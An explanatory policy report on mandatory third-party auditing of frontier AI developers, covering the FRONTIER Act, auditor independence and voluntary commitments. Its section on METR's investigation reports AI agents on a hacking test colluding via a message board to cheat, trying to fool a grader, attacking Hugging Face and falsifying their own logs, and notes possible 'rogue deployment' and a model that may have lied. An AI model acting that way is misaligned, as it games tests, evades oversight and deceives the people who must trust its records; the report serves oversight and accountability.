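| Review | Companies covered | Reviewer | What the reviewer judges | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Large frontier developers | Any competent third party without a financial interest | Compliance with the Act's framework and transparency section | Annual |
| June federal draft | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Licensed IVO | Compliance and adequacy | Reportedly semi-annual |
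| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Large frontier developers | Any competent third party without a financial interest | Compliance with the framework | Annual |
| FRONTIER Act assessment | Very large frontier developers | Licensed IVO | Adequacy of the framework, management, monitoring and safeguards | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

A very large developer would need both reviews. The change extends compliance audits to companies with little revenue and heavy spending, but exempts some substantial companies from a review of adequacy. For example, a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue would have needed an IVO under the June draft. Its revenue over 36 months would be $6 billion, which meets the revenue threshold for the top tier of the July bill, but it would not be in that tier if it had spent less than $10 billion on AI development over the same period.

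The compliance audit in the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives largely copies the Illinois audit, but gives the auditor a stronger right to timely access to materials, records, personnel and systems. The audit covers only the developer's framework, so the auditor wouldn't necessarily check its reports on new models or its incident reports.

An IVO would apply a more ambitious standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

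The bill's definition weighs a model's risks against its benefits, so a model can pass while remaining quite dangerous. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the model brings $5 billion in annual benefits, it passes, although many people would not call a 1% annual chance of such a disaster acceptably low. The bill doesn't specify how an IVO should compare deaths with economic gains. Under the definition, an IVO also has to determine only whether the benefits exceed the risk, not whether a cheap additional safeguard would reduce the risk further.

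The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan covering its tests and measures, how it would prescribe corrective action, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Subcontractors would follow the same rules. This would let a small IVO hire a biosecurity laboratory, for example, for one part of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole.

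The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if the IVO seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and could show that the developer had ignored it. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to record the problems they find.

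A licensed IVO would, however, be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the plaintiff had clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. An IVO that was merely careless could lose its license but would not have to compensate anyone.

The bill's supporters include groups that helped develop the idea. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for licensing competing organizations without writing a single testing method into law. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, AVERI's US policy director, called the auditing provisions "strong" and asked for further improvements.

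The proposal in Trahan's November summary would guarantee auditors access, have the government assign them to developers, and provide for recommended corrections. The July bill already provides for IVO access and recommended corrections, so the most significant change is government assignment, which would stop a developer from choosing its own auditor. The practical effect will depend on the bill's wording, such as whether "access" includes the right to run tests on an unreleased model.

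Anthropic's draft federal bill, AEGIS, would assign its 72-hour alert duty to registered evaluators. Registration can mean little more than adding a name to an official list, whereas licensing normally requires an official to judge the applicant first. The scheme's value would therefore depend heavily on what evaluators had to show to register.

### An audit cycle under the FRONTIER Act

The July text sets out most of the steps in an IVO's work. Suppose a very large developer receives an assessment report on March 1.

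| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Before the assessment | The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems |
| March 1 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| By March 15 | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommendations |
| By March 22 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
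| By March 31 | The developer sends the Under Secretary its framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion |
| By March 31 | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the March 1 report |
| By September 1 | The IVO submits its next report |

During the assessment, the developer can impose security rules only if they are reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In its report, the IVO must describe any serious limit on its access. A company that refused to show the IVO a security log could therefore have its refusal made public and could also face the bill's daily penalties.

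Sending the report to the developer and an official at the same time prevents the developer from asking for changes before the official sees it. The developer can't withhold the final report, but it may still influence the conclusions during the assessment, since a careful auditor will discuss its findings with the developer's staff to correct factual mistakes.

The developer doesn't have to publish the IVO's opinion of March 22, so readers might learn that the IVO found a serious weakness without learning whether it considered the proposed repair good enough. The developer can also redact the published report, but must describe and justify each redaction. If a federal or participating state official thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it.

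Scheduled assessments are six months apart, but the product can change in a week, so the bill also requires reports between them. Suppose the IVO determines on May 10 that a new capability has made its earlier conclusion invalid. It must send a supplemental report by May 17. The developer then has until May 24 to respond to the IVO, and the IVO has until May 31 to give an opinion. The Under Secretary must have both the response and the opinion by June 7. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident.

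If the IVO finds that shortcomings in a model's safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order suspending the model.

For less urgent problems, the developer must describe its corrective action, but the assessment section doesn't directly require it to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The developer would violate the bill by lying about its plans or filing late, but perhaps not by openly declining to fix a fault. The Under Secretary could close this gap in the regulations the bill calls for on when corrective action is mandatory. Fathom wants Congress to give the government more tools to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

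The first cycle could be a long way off. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting the first license. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first license is granted to one with capacity to take on work. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and that license came nine months later, these developers could wait until December 1, 2028, to hire an IVO. The first six-monthly report would be due around June 2029.

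### California, New York and the European Union

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. Advocates also sought audits in New York, but neither state's law requires them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. SB 53 still requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. A developer can comply by describing a modest use of third parties, without an outside review of its practices as a whole.

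Two other California bills address auditing but would not themselves require frontier developers to undergo an audit. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. A developer that chose certification would gain a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405 would require auditors to enroll with a state agency and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The enrollment rules could be useful if California later adopted an audit requirement like the one in Illinois.

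The EU Code of Practice asks developers to use independent external evaluators when they assess a model for systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A developer is exempt if the model is similar in safety to one it has already assessed, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The external evaluators test models and don't necessarily review the whole company, so their work is closer to capability evaluation and adversarial testing than to an audit in AVERI's sense. It may still reveal more about a model's dangers than an Illinois audit, because testing the model can uncover problems that the company's paperwork doesn't mention.

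### The voluntary promises of September 2026

Two sets of promises in September could bring outside reviewers into American companies sooner than any statute. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators inside AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

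An embedded evaluator could see things that an annual auditor would miss, such as how staff use models that the company never releases. When OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on June 27 and let a hacking test continue, an embedded evaluator could have questioned the decision that day, while an auditor who arrived six months later could only have recorded it.

The evaluator's usefulness depends on what they can do with what they learn. Someone who can attend meetings but may not contact a regulator or publish a finding is in effect a consultant. The company would also need to settle in advance whether it can end the arrangement after a critical report. A statute can set these terms for every developer, whereas a voluntary commitment leaves each company to negotiate its own.

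President Trump's accord with six technology companies followed on September 29. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that dropped its auditor would face criticism but no penalty under it.

The accord and the embedded evaluators could complement each other. The evaluators would follow daily decisions, and the external auditor could compare a year of those decisions with the company's commitments. But an external auditor's work can range from checking whether a safety committee met on schedule to testing models with their safeguards off. To show that it had kept its promise in a meaningful way, a company could publish the auditor's name, the questions the auditor asked and the access the auditor received.

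### What outsiders have reviewed so far

By December 2025, nobody had carried out a frontier AI audit that fully met AVERI's definition, according to Brundage and colleagues, but there were partial examples. METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models could sabotage the company's work, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released publicly, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems.

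Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model, but weaker evidence for company-wide audits, because the institutes mostly tested models and did not judge whether managers were following a framework.

Most outside assessments were much shallower. In the same survey, the typical evaluator had only an ordinary user's access, and few examined a company's management or safety culture. Assessments were usually one-off, and companies often updated their systems without asking for another. Contracts were confidential, so the public seldom knew what an evaluator had been unable to examine.

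METR and Redwood Research's analysis of the Hugging Face attack was far more detailed than a brief mention of outside testing in a company's release notes. But it covered only the agents' conduct in one incident in July 2026, which isn't enough to establish whether the company kept all its safety commitments that year.

As of early December 2026, no audit report under the White House accord was publicly known, and neither was any report from an embedded evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI, though auditors and evaluators may have begun work privately. Neither federal licensing of IVOs nor the Illinois audit duty has begun.

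## Whether auditors can be independent of the companies they audit

An auditor is independent to the extent that it can report bad news about a company without losing money, work or access. This depends on four things:

- **Who chooses the auditor.** A company that can replace its auditor can get rid of a strict one.
- **Who pays.** A fee from the company does less harm if somebody else sets the amount and the company can't withhold it.
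- **What other business links exist.** An auditor might also sell the company consulting, own its shares or hope to work there.
- **Who controls access and publication.** A company can influence the conclusion by limiting what the auditor sees or what the public reads.

The Illinois law and the July FRONTIER Act restrict financial links between auditors and developers, but both let the developer pick its auditor. OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement in a June 2026 blueprint for federal law. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of that blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that the audited company would hire and pay the auditor.

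### How a company can shop for leniency

Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's results, but the developer still decides whether to hire the same auditor next year. Suppose two auditors compete for a contract, and one has severely criticized three of its last ten clients while the other has criticized none. The developer can choose the more lenient auditor without asking it for anything improper, and the stricter one will learn that it can lose work by criticizing clients.

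Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Even honest auditors may become biased toward the companies they audit. Some psychological research suggests that people can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, an evaluator who works inside an AI company for a year might become more lenient without noticing.

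### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from a field experiment on factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Under the original system, a plant hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than taking the measurements would cost.

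Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

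1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

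Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what came out of the chimneys and pipes in both groups. The dust figures in the table are for suspended particulate matter, a mixture of small airborne particles and droplets.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
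| Average payment for an audit | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that repeat measurements placed in that range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of dust readings broke the limit, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they were inventing results that would look legal without attracting attention. The new rules greatly reduced false reporting, but the dust figures show that they didn't end it.

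Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. This is strong evidence that the new rules changed the auditors' behavior, since a difference in which firms took part can't explain the gap.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell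 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Nearly all of the reduction in pollution from honest audits came from the dirtiest plants, which expected severe penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator ordered or threatened a shutdown in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

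Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, similarly said that outside testers of AI "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (interview quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so their experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or repeat measurements. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. The study lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they were checking. The researchers tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but these figures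 depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor has any say, and plants pay a fixed amount.

### Financial auditing and online platforms

American financial auditing took a different approach after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. By 2000, Andersen was earning slightly more from other services it sold Enron than from the audit. Andersen collapsed in 2002.

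Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and it required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor. The partner in charge of an audit must now hand over to a colleague after five years. The Act also created a nonprofit oversight board, which decides which firms can audit public companies, investigates them and can fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms periodically, but it didn't.

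Managers no longer formally choose their company's auditor, but the company still pays it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. The American approach therefore relies heavily on supervising audit firms.

There is some evidence that supervision helps even when the client still pays the auditor. In Gujarat, auditors working under the old rules reported more accurately after one of their plants received a surprise repeat measurement. The researchers treat this result as tentative. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. An oversight body for AI auditors would probably need to repeat some of their work, because checking an auditor's paperwork wouldn't reveal an invented result.

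In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made when decisions are taken. Such records matter because auditors usually arrive after the decisions. If managers explain a risky release only when an auditor asks, they can fit the explanation to what happened afterwards.

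Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must also pay for their own independent audits, at least once a year. The Act bans fees that depend on the result, restricts the other services an auditor can provide to the platform, and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with a platform. The first reports, published in late 2024, identified failures to comply, so auditors paid by their clients don't always approve everything. But the Act doesn't require anyone to repeat a random sample of the auditors' checks, as the colleges did in Gujarat, so readers have no similar way to estimate how many problems the auditors missed.

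### Why independence is harder in AI

AI auditors have very few possible clients. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories and says that a pool of people qualified to audit them does not meaningfully exist yet. An AI auditor with two clients would lose half its work if one left, whereas a team in Gujarat auditing the maximum of 15 plants a year would have lost about 7%.

A market with few auditors could also encourage honesty, since each auditor's reputation is better known and worth more. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument in part, but say that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets don't produce reliable reporting without oversight.

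Auditors and developers also recruit from the same small group of specialists. An auditor may be reviewing former colleagues or hoping for a job at the company, and one who still holds shares in a former employer would profit if it did well. A strict ban on former employees would remove these conflicts, but it would also exclude many of the people who understand the systems. More practical rules would require auditors to sell their shares, bar them from reviewing recent employers, and make them wait before joining a company they had audited.

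The need for access can compromise even an evaluator that takes no money from the company it evaluates. The evaluator needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model or read internal documents, and a company that dislikes one report can invite a different evaluator next time. METR and Redwood Research's long analysis of the Hugging Face attack shows that evaluators can produce detailed work at a developer's invitation, but OpenAI was free not to invite them. A legal right of access would help, provided the company couldn't escape it by changing auditors.

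The hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy is the repeat measurement. If an auditor reports that a model answered 55% of a set of biological weapons questions correctly, a second evaluator can run the same questions on the same version of the model, and a large gap between the results would need an explanation. However, no second measurement can prove whether the company's safeguards are adequate. Officials could ask another expert to review the auditor's reasoning, but honest experts may disagree. An accuracy bonus would therefore suit test results much better than judgments about acceptable risk.

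### Random or government assignment

Trahan's November summary proposes that the government assign auditors. This most directly addresses the problem of developers shopping for a lenient auditor, because a developer can't dismiss an auditor it didn't choose. Picking at random from qualified firms would also prevent officials from choosing a friendly auditor for one company and a hostile one for another.

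One argument against assigning auditors to companies is that it weakens competition, which Fathom counts among the July bill's strengths. If a random draw decides who gets the work, auditors gain less by improving. However, auditors who compete for clients have to offer what clients want, which may be a cheap and favorable report. Officials can keep some competition under assignment by giving more work to firms whose results hold up in repeat tests.

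An assigned auditor may know little about the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client, which seems to be the case with AI companies. A three-year term would let auditors use what they learn for longer, but it would also give them and the company's staff more time to become close.

### Pooled fees

Under a pooled system, developers pay into a central fund that pays the auditors, so no developer can cut an auditor's fee after a critical report. Pooling does little on its own, though, because a developer that still chooses its auditor can give next year's work to a more lenient one.

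The fee also has to be high enough to pay for a proper audit. Gujarat's old prices were often too low to pay for real measurements, and a public fund with too low a rate would have the same problem. A high flat fee, however, gives an auditor no reason to work harder unless somebody checks the results. Developers would also argue over how to divide the cost. Equal shares would fall hardest on the smallest company, while shares based on revenue would let a heavily funded laboratory with few sales pay almost nothing.

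### Rotation and loss of a license

Khan lists auditor rotation among the standard fixes for conflicts of interest. A new auditor can notice problems that the last one had stopped questioning, and an auditor who expects a successor has a reason not to leave embarrassing mistakes for the successor to find.

Gujarat's old system already had a rotation rule, which limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, but false reporting was still widespread. A departing auditor still needs other clients and may want a reputation for leniency. Rotation would also be expensive in AI because each new auditor would have to learn the company's systems, and there may be few firms to rotate among.

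The threat of losing a license has a similar weakness. Gujarat's regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports, but that threat meant little when hardly anyone checked the readings. The FRONTIER Act's rules on revoking an IVO's license would be just as weak unless somebody checked the IVO's work.

Revoking a license becomes harder as the number of auditors falls. If only three IVOs had licenses, removing one could leave a developer without its required assessment, so officials might tolerate poor work. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of dominant international accounting firms from five to four, and regulators have worried about losing another ever since. Officials could use smaller penalties first, such as a fine or a ban on new clients, and keep revocation for serious cases.

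### A yearly review by the Government Accountability Office

The FRONTIER Act would direct the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent of AI developers. According to PolicyRisk, the GAO would also monitor whether the audit market has enough capacity.

A review of auditors by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would be useful because some conflicts of interest are visible only across the whole market. One former AI laboratory employee at an auditor may mean little, but Congress should know if most of the auditors' senior staff came from the same two laboratories. The GAO also works for Congress, so it doesn't answer to the department that would license the auditors.

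But a GAO review doesn't change who picks or pays an auditor, and Congress could ignore it. It might also describe a problem a year after a bad audit had influenced a model's release. The review would be stronger if the GAO could read the auditors' working papers and have specialists repeat some of their tests, but that would require expertise that is already scarce.

### Audits by a government body

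Government officials could do the audits themselves. Khan compares private AI auditing with FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, which relies on accredited private assessors. That model makes sense when there are too many assessments for the government to handle. She argues that with about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster to set up and easier to keep independent. It would also keep the work close to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. She accepts that a mix of public and private assessors may be reasonable if the number of models grows.

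The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would have the National Security Agency review certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days for each review, with a possible 30-day extension. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

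Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a new federal authority that would manage testing and charge AI companies for their charters, or licenses to operate. Her proposal is a framework and has not been introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

Public auditors would still have conflicts of interest. Khan expects a government evaluator to need people who have worked at frontier laboratories, which makes movement between the two close to unavoidable. Special hiring rules could let the evaluator recruit these people quickly, but its pay wouldn't match private salaries. Developers could also influence the results by helping to design the tests and supplying the data, even if a public body published the final method.

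The government also has its own interests. An administration may want to help a company it likes, punish one it doesn't, or get a useful model into service quickly. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, so it might value the hacking abilities it was supposed to treat as a danger. A public auditor would need a fixed budget, protection from political dismissal and a duty to publish its main findings.

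Auditors also need enough capacity to finish reviews on time. Gottheimer's bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed the review deadline, and OpenAI's blueprint contains a similar rule for CAISI. Under either rule, an understaffed auditor could approve a model by running out of time. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would be safer, but repeated extensions could let a slow agency delay a harmless product for months.

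### A possible combination

Because there are so few developers, Congress could combine several remedies. Officials would assign private auditors by lot for three-year terms and pay them from a common fund. Government specialists would handle classified tests and repeat a random sample of the private auditors' other tests. The private auditors would provide extra staff and a second opinion, and the repeat tests would make it risky for them to invent results or work carelessly.

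This need not be expensive for the companies. Suppose each audit cost $10 million a year and repeat testing added 10%. Five developers would each pay $11 million, or $55 million in total. For each company, $11 million is about 0.3% of $3.3 billion, the minimum annual spending on AI development for the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

Finding enough qualified people would be harder. If only two private firms could do the work, a random draw would offer little choice, and a conflict of interest at one firm would leave none. The government could do most of the audits itself at first and assign more to private firms as they qualified.

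## The arguments for and against making audits mandatory

Developers can already hire outside reviewers whenever they like, so supporters of a legal mandate have to show why that isn't enough. Their reasoning runs like this:

1. Nobody should rely on a developer's safety claims until someone else has checked them.
2. Outsiders with enough access can find what the company missed or left out.
3. Voluntary audits won't reach the companies that most need them.
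4. The benefits of compulsory audits exceed the costs.

The first two claims are equally good reasons for a company to hire an auditor voluntarily, so a critic can accept them and still oppose a mandate. The case for a mandate depends on the other two claims.

### Whether developers' claims need checking

A developer has reasons to describe its safety work favorably, and outsiders can see little of that work. Publishing more would only partly help because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

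The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel grades AI companies, describes a gap at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI between what leaders say and how their companies behave. It calls the companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety". This is weaker evidence than a documented error, because the institute campaigns for binding rules and the grades are matters of judgment. The Medicare case includes a documented error, as OpenAI's first notice to Services Australia missed the credentials its model had retrieved. That may have been an honest mistake, but it would have misled a reader either way.

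An auditor with access to a company's records could check whether its risk report leaves out the most alarming information, which readers can't tell from the report alone. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much alarming information Anthropic volunteered in its 186-page report of August 2026. But his favorable verdict depends on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it".

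Other companies say very little about their practices. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, observes that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory, general terms. The first claim holds for both kinds of company, but an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its promises will have much less to check when the framework is this vague.

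### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack tested in detail what outsiders can find. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI's offices, where OpenAI let them read its agents' messages and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

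The original plan allowed two days for the investigation, from July 29 to July 31. For that visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts (records of what each agent did and thought), which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. In its drafts, METR noted that the data were incomplete and raised questions about them. OpenAI invited the team back twice in August and eventually provided 1,196 transcripts, covering most of the agents that had used the main message board. If the investigation had ended on schedule, the team would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually reviewed.

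The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its creators say that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents joined in, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

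Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden data without breaking into anything. But they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they tried to fool it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the data they already had.

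Some agents also learned to falsify their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case it found was a small and obvious test, but it couldn't rule out subtler cases. Any audit that relies on logs may therefore be using evidence that the agents under investigation have altered.

These findings point to causes that a developer can fix, such as impossible tasks and a software store that doesn't keep agents apart. They don't clearly prove that outsiders found something OpenAI would have missed, since OpenAI was investigating at the same time and drew on METR's work for its own report. The limits of the investigation are also informative:

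| Subject | What METR could examine | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main board | Some messages sent by other routes, and whether agents had altered the board's records |
| Agents' actions | About 1,300 transcripts in total | Small gaps in most transcripts |
| The main model in the attack | Transcripts of its behavior | How it would behave in new tests, because OpenAI had deactivated it |
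| OpenAI's computer systems | Data that OpenAI supplied on request | The systems themselves, to which METR had no direct access |
| Events before and after the attack | A brief look at events from June 26 | Agents' message boards in training since May, and break-ins at OpenAI after July 13 |
| OpenAI's response | Nothing | Its safeguards, its investigation and its plan for repairs |

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it. Because the two reports came out on the same day, a reader could easily think METR had confirmed OpenAI's account.

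OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

METR also admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. This is one of the best arguments for a mandate, because an auditor with a legal right of access doesn't need to be invited back. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. If companies won't offer that voluntarily, the commenter suggested,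 Congress should consider requiring it for sufficiently severe incidents.

Auditors with a legal right of access could still lack the time to review the evidence themselves. In METR's investigation, three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. That model made errors, tended to accept the agents' view of events, and had taken part in the attack. METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. An auditor could reduce this risk by repeating the analysis with another company's model and giving people more time to check the results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation, including how training produced the behavior, could take weeks or months.

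### Checking whether companies reported their incidents

A regulator can't use a reporting deadline to check whether a company reported everything it should have. If the regulator receives no reports in a year, there may have been no incidents, or the company may have failed to notice one, wrongly decided that it wasn't reportable, or hidden it.

An auditor can distinguish between these possibilities by starting with records that the company's reporting team didn't choose:

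1. Collect security alerts, records of interrupted tests, complaints from outsiders and concerns raised by employees.
2. Take a random sample and trace each item to the company's decision on whether to report it.
3. Compare the reports the company filed with its logs, including the date on which it discovered each incident.
4. Search some of the raw logs for events that never triggered an alert.

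METR tested its data with a similar method. It picked 100 messages at random from the agents' board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From the results, it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Suppose a developer had 2,000 security alerts in a year and its staff wrongly dismissed 100 of them. An auditor who examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those mistakes. If the staff had wrongly dismissed only 20, the chance would fall to a little under half. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting habitual under-reporting but can easily miss a single concealed disaster. The auditor should examine every severe alert and sample the rest.

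Auditors should look at alerts that staff dismissed, such as OpenAI's alert of June 27, which staff didn't think was serious enough to stop the hacking test. Even an auditor who arrived months later could have asked whether staff were dismissing similar alerts elsewhere.

Mandatory audits would also give developers a stronger reason to meet a reporting deadline, since a later audit could expose an incident they had failed to report. But legislators would first have to extend the Illinois and FRONTIER Act compliance audits to cover incident reports. They should also require tamper-resistant logs, which federal guidance only recommends.

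### Whether voluntary audits are enough

Some companies have voluntarily given outside reviewers more access than any American law requires. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluators had received. This included access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", operating without human knowledge.

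xAI, the company with the cursory framework, was not among the four. It doesn't refuse all contact with outside evaluators, since METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists it among the companies that have provided access to models. But a company that expects a bad result can decline a deeper review, and one that takes part can leave out awkward subjects, as the limits on the Hugging Face investigation show.

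The September White House accord complicates the argument for a mandate, because xAI signed it too. If all six signatories hire competent outside auditors, voluntary audits will cover the best-known American developers. But the accord is unenforceable, so a company could hire a lenient auditor or stop commissioning audits after a year.

Customers and insurers could also pressure developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defense, and that they clarify which AI risks insurance must cover. This could work well for a developer that wants federal contracts, but it would do less about a company that uses its riskiest model only internally, because that model has no customers.

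An American audit mandate would be hard to enforce against Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Qwen. METR has evaluated models from both without the companies' involvement, but it can't inspect their offices or unreleased models that way.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

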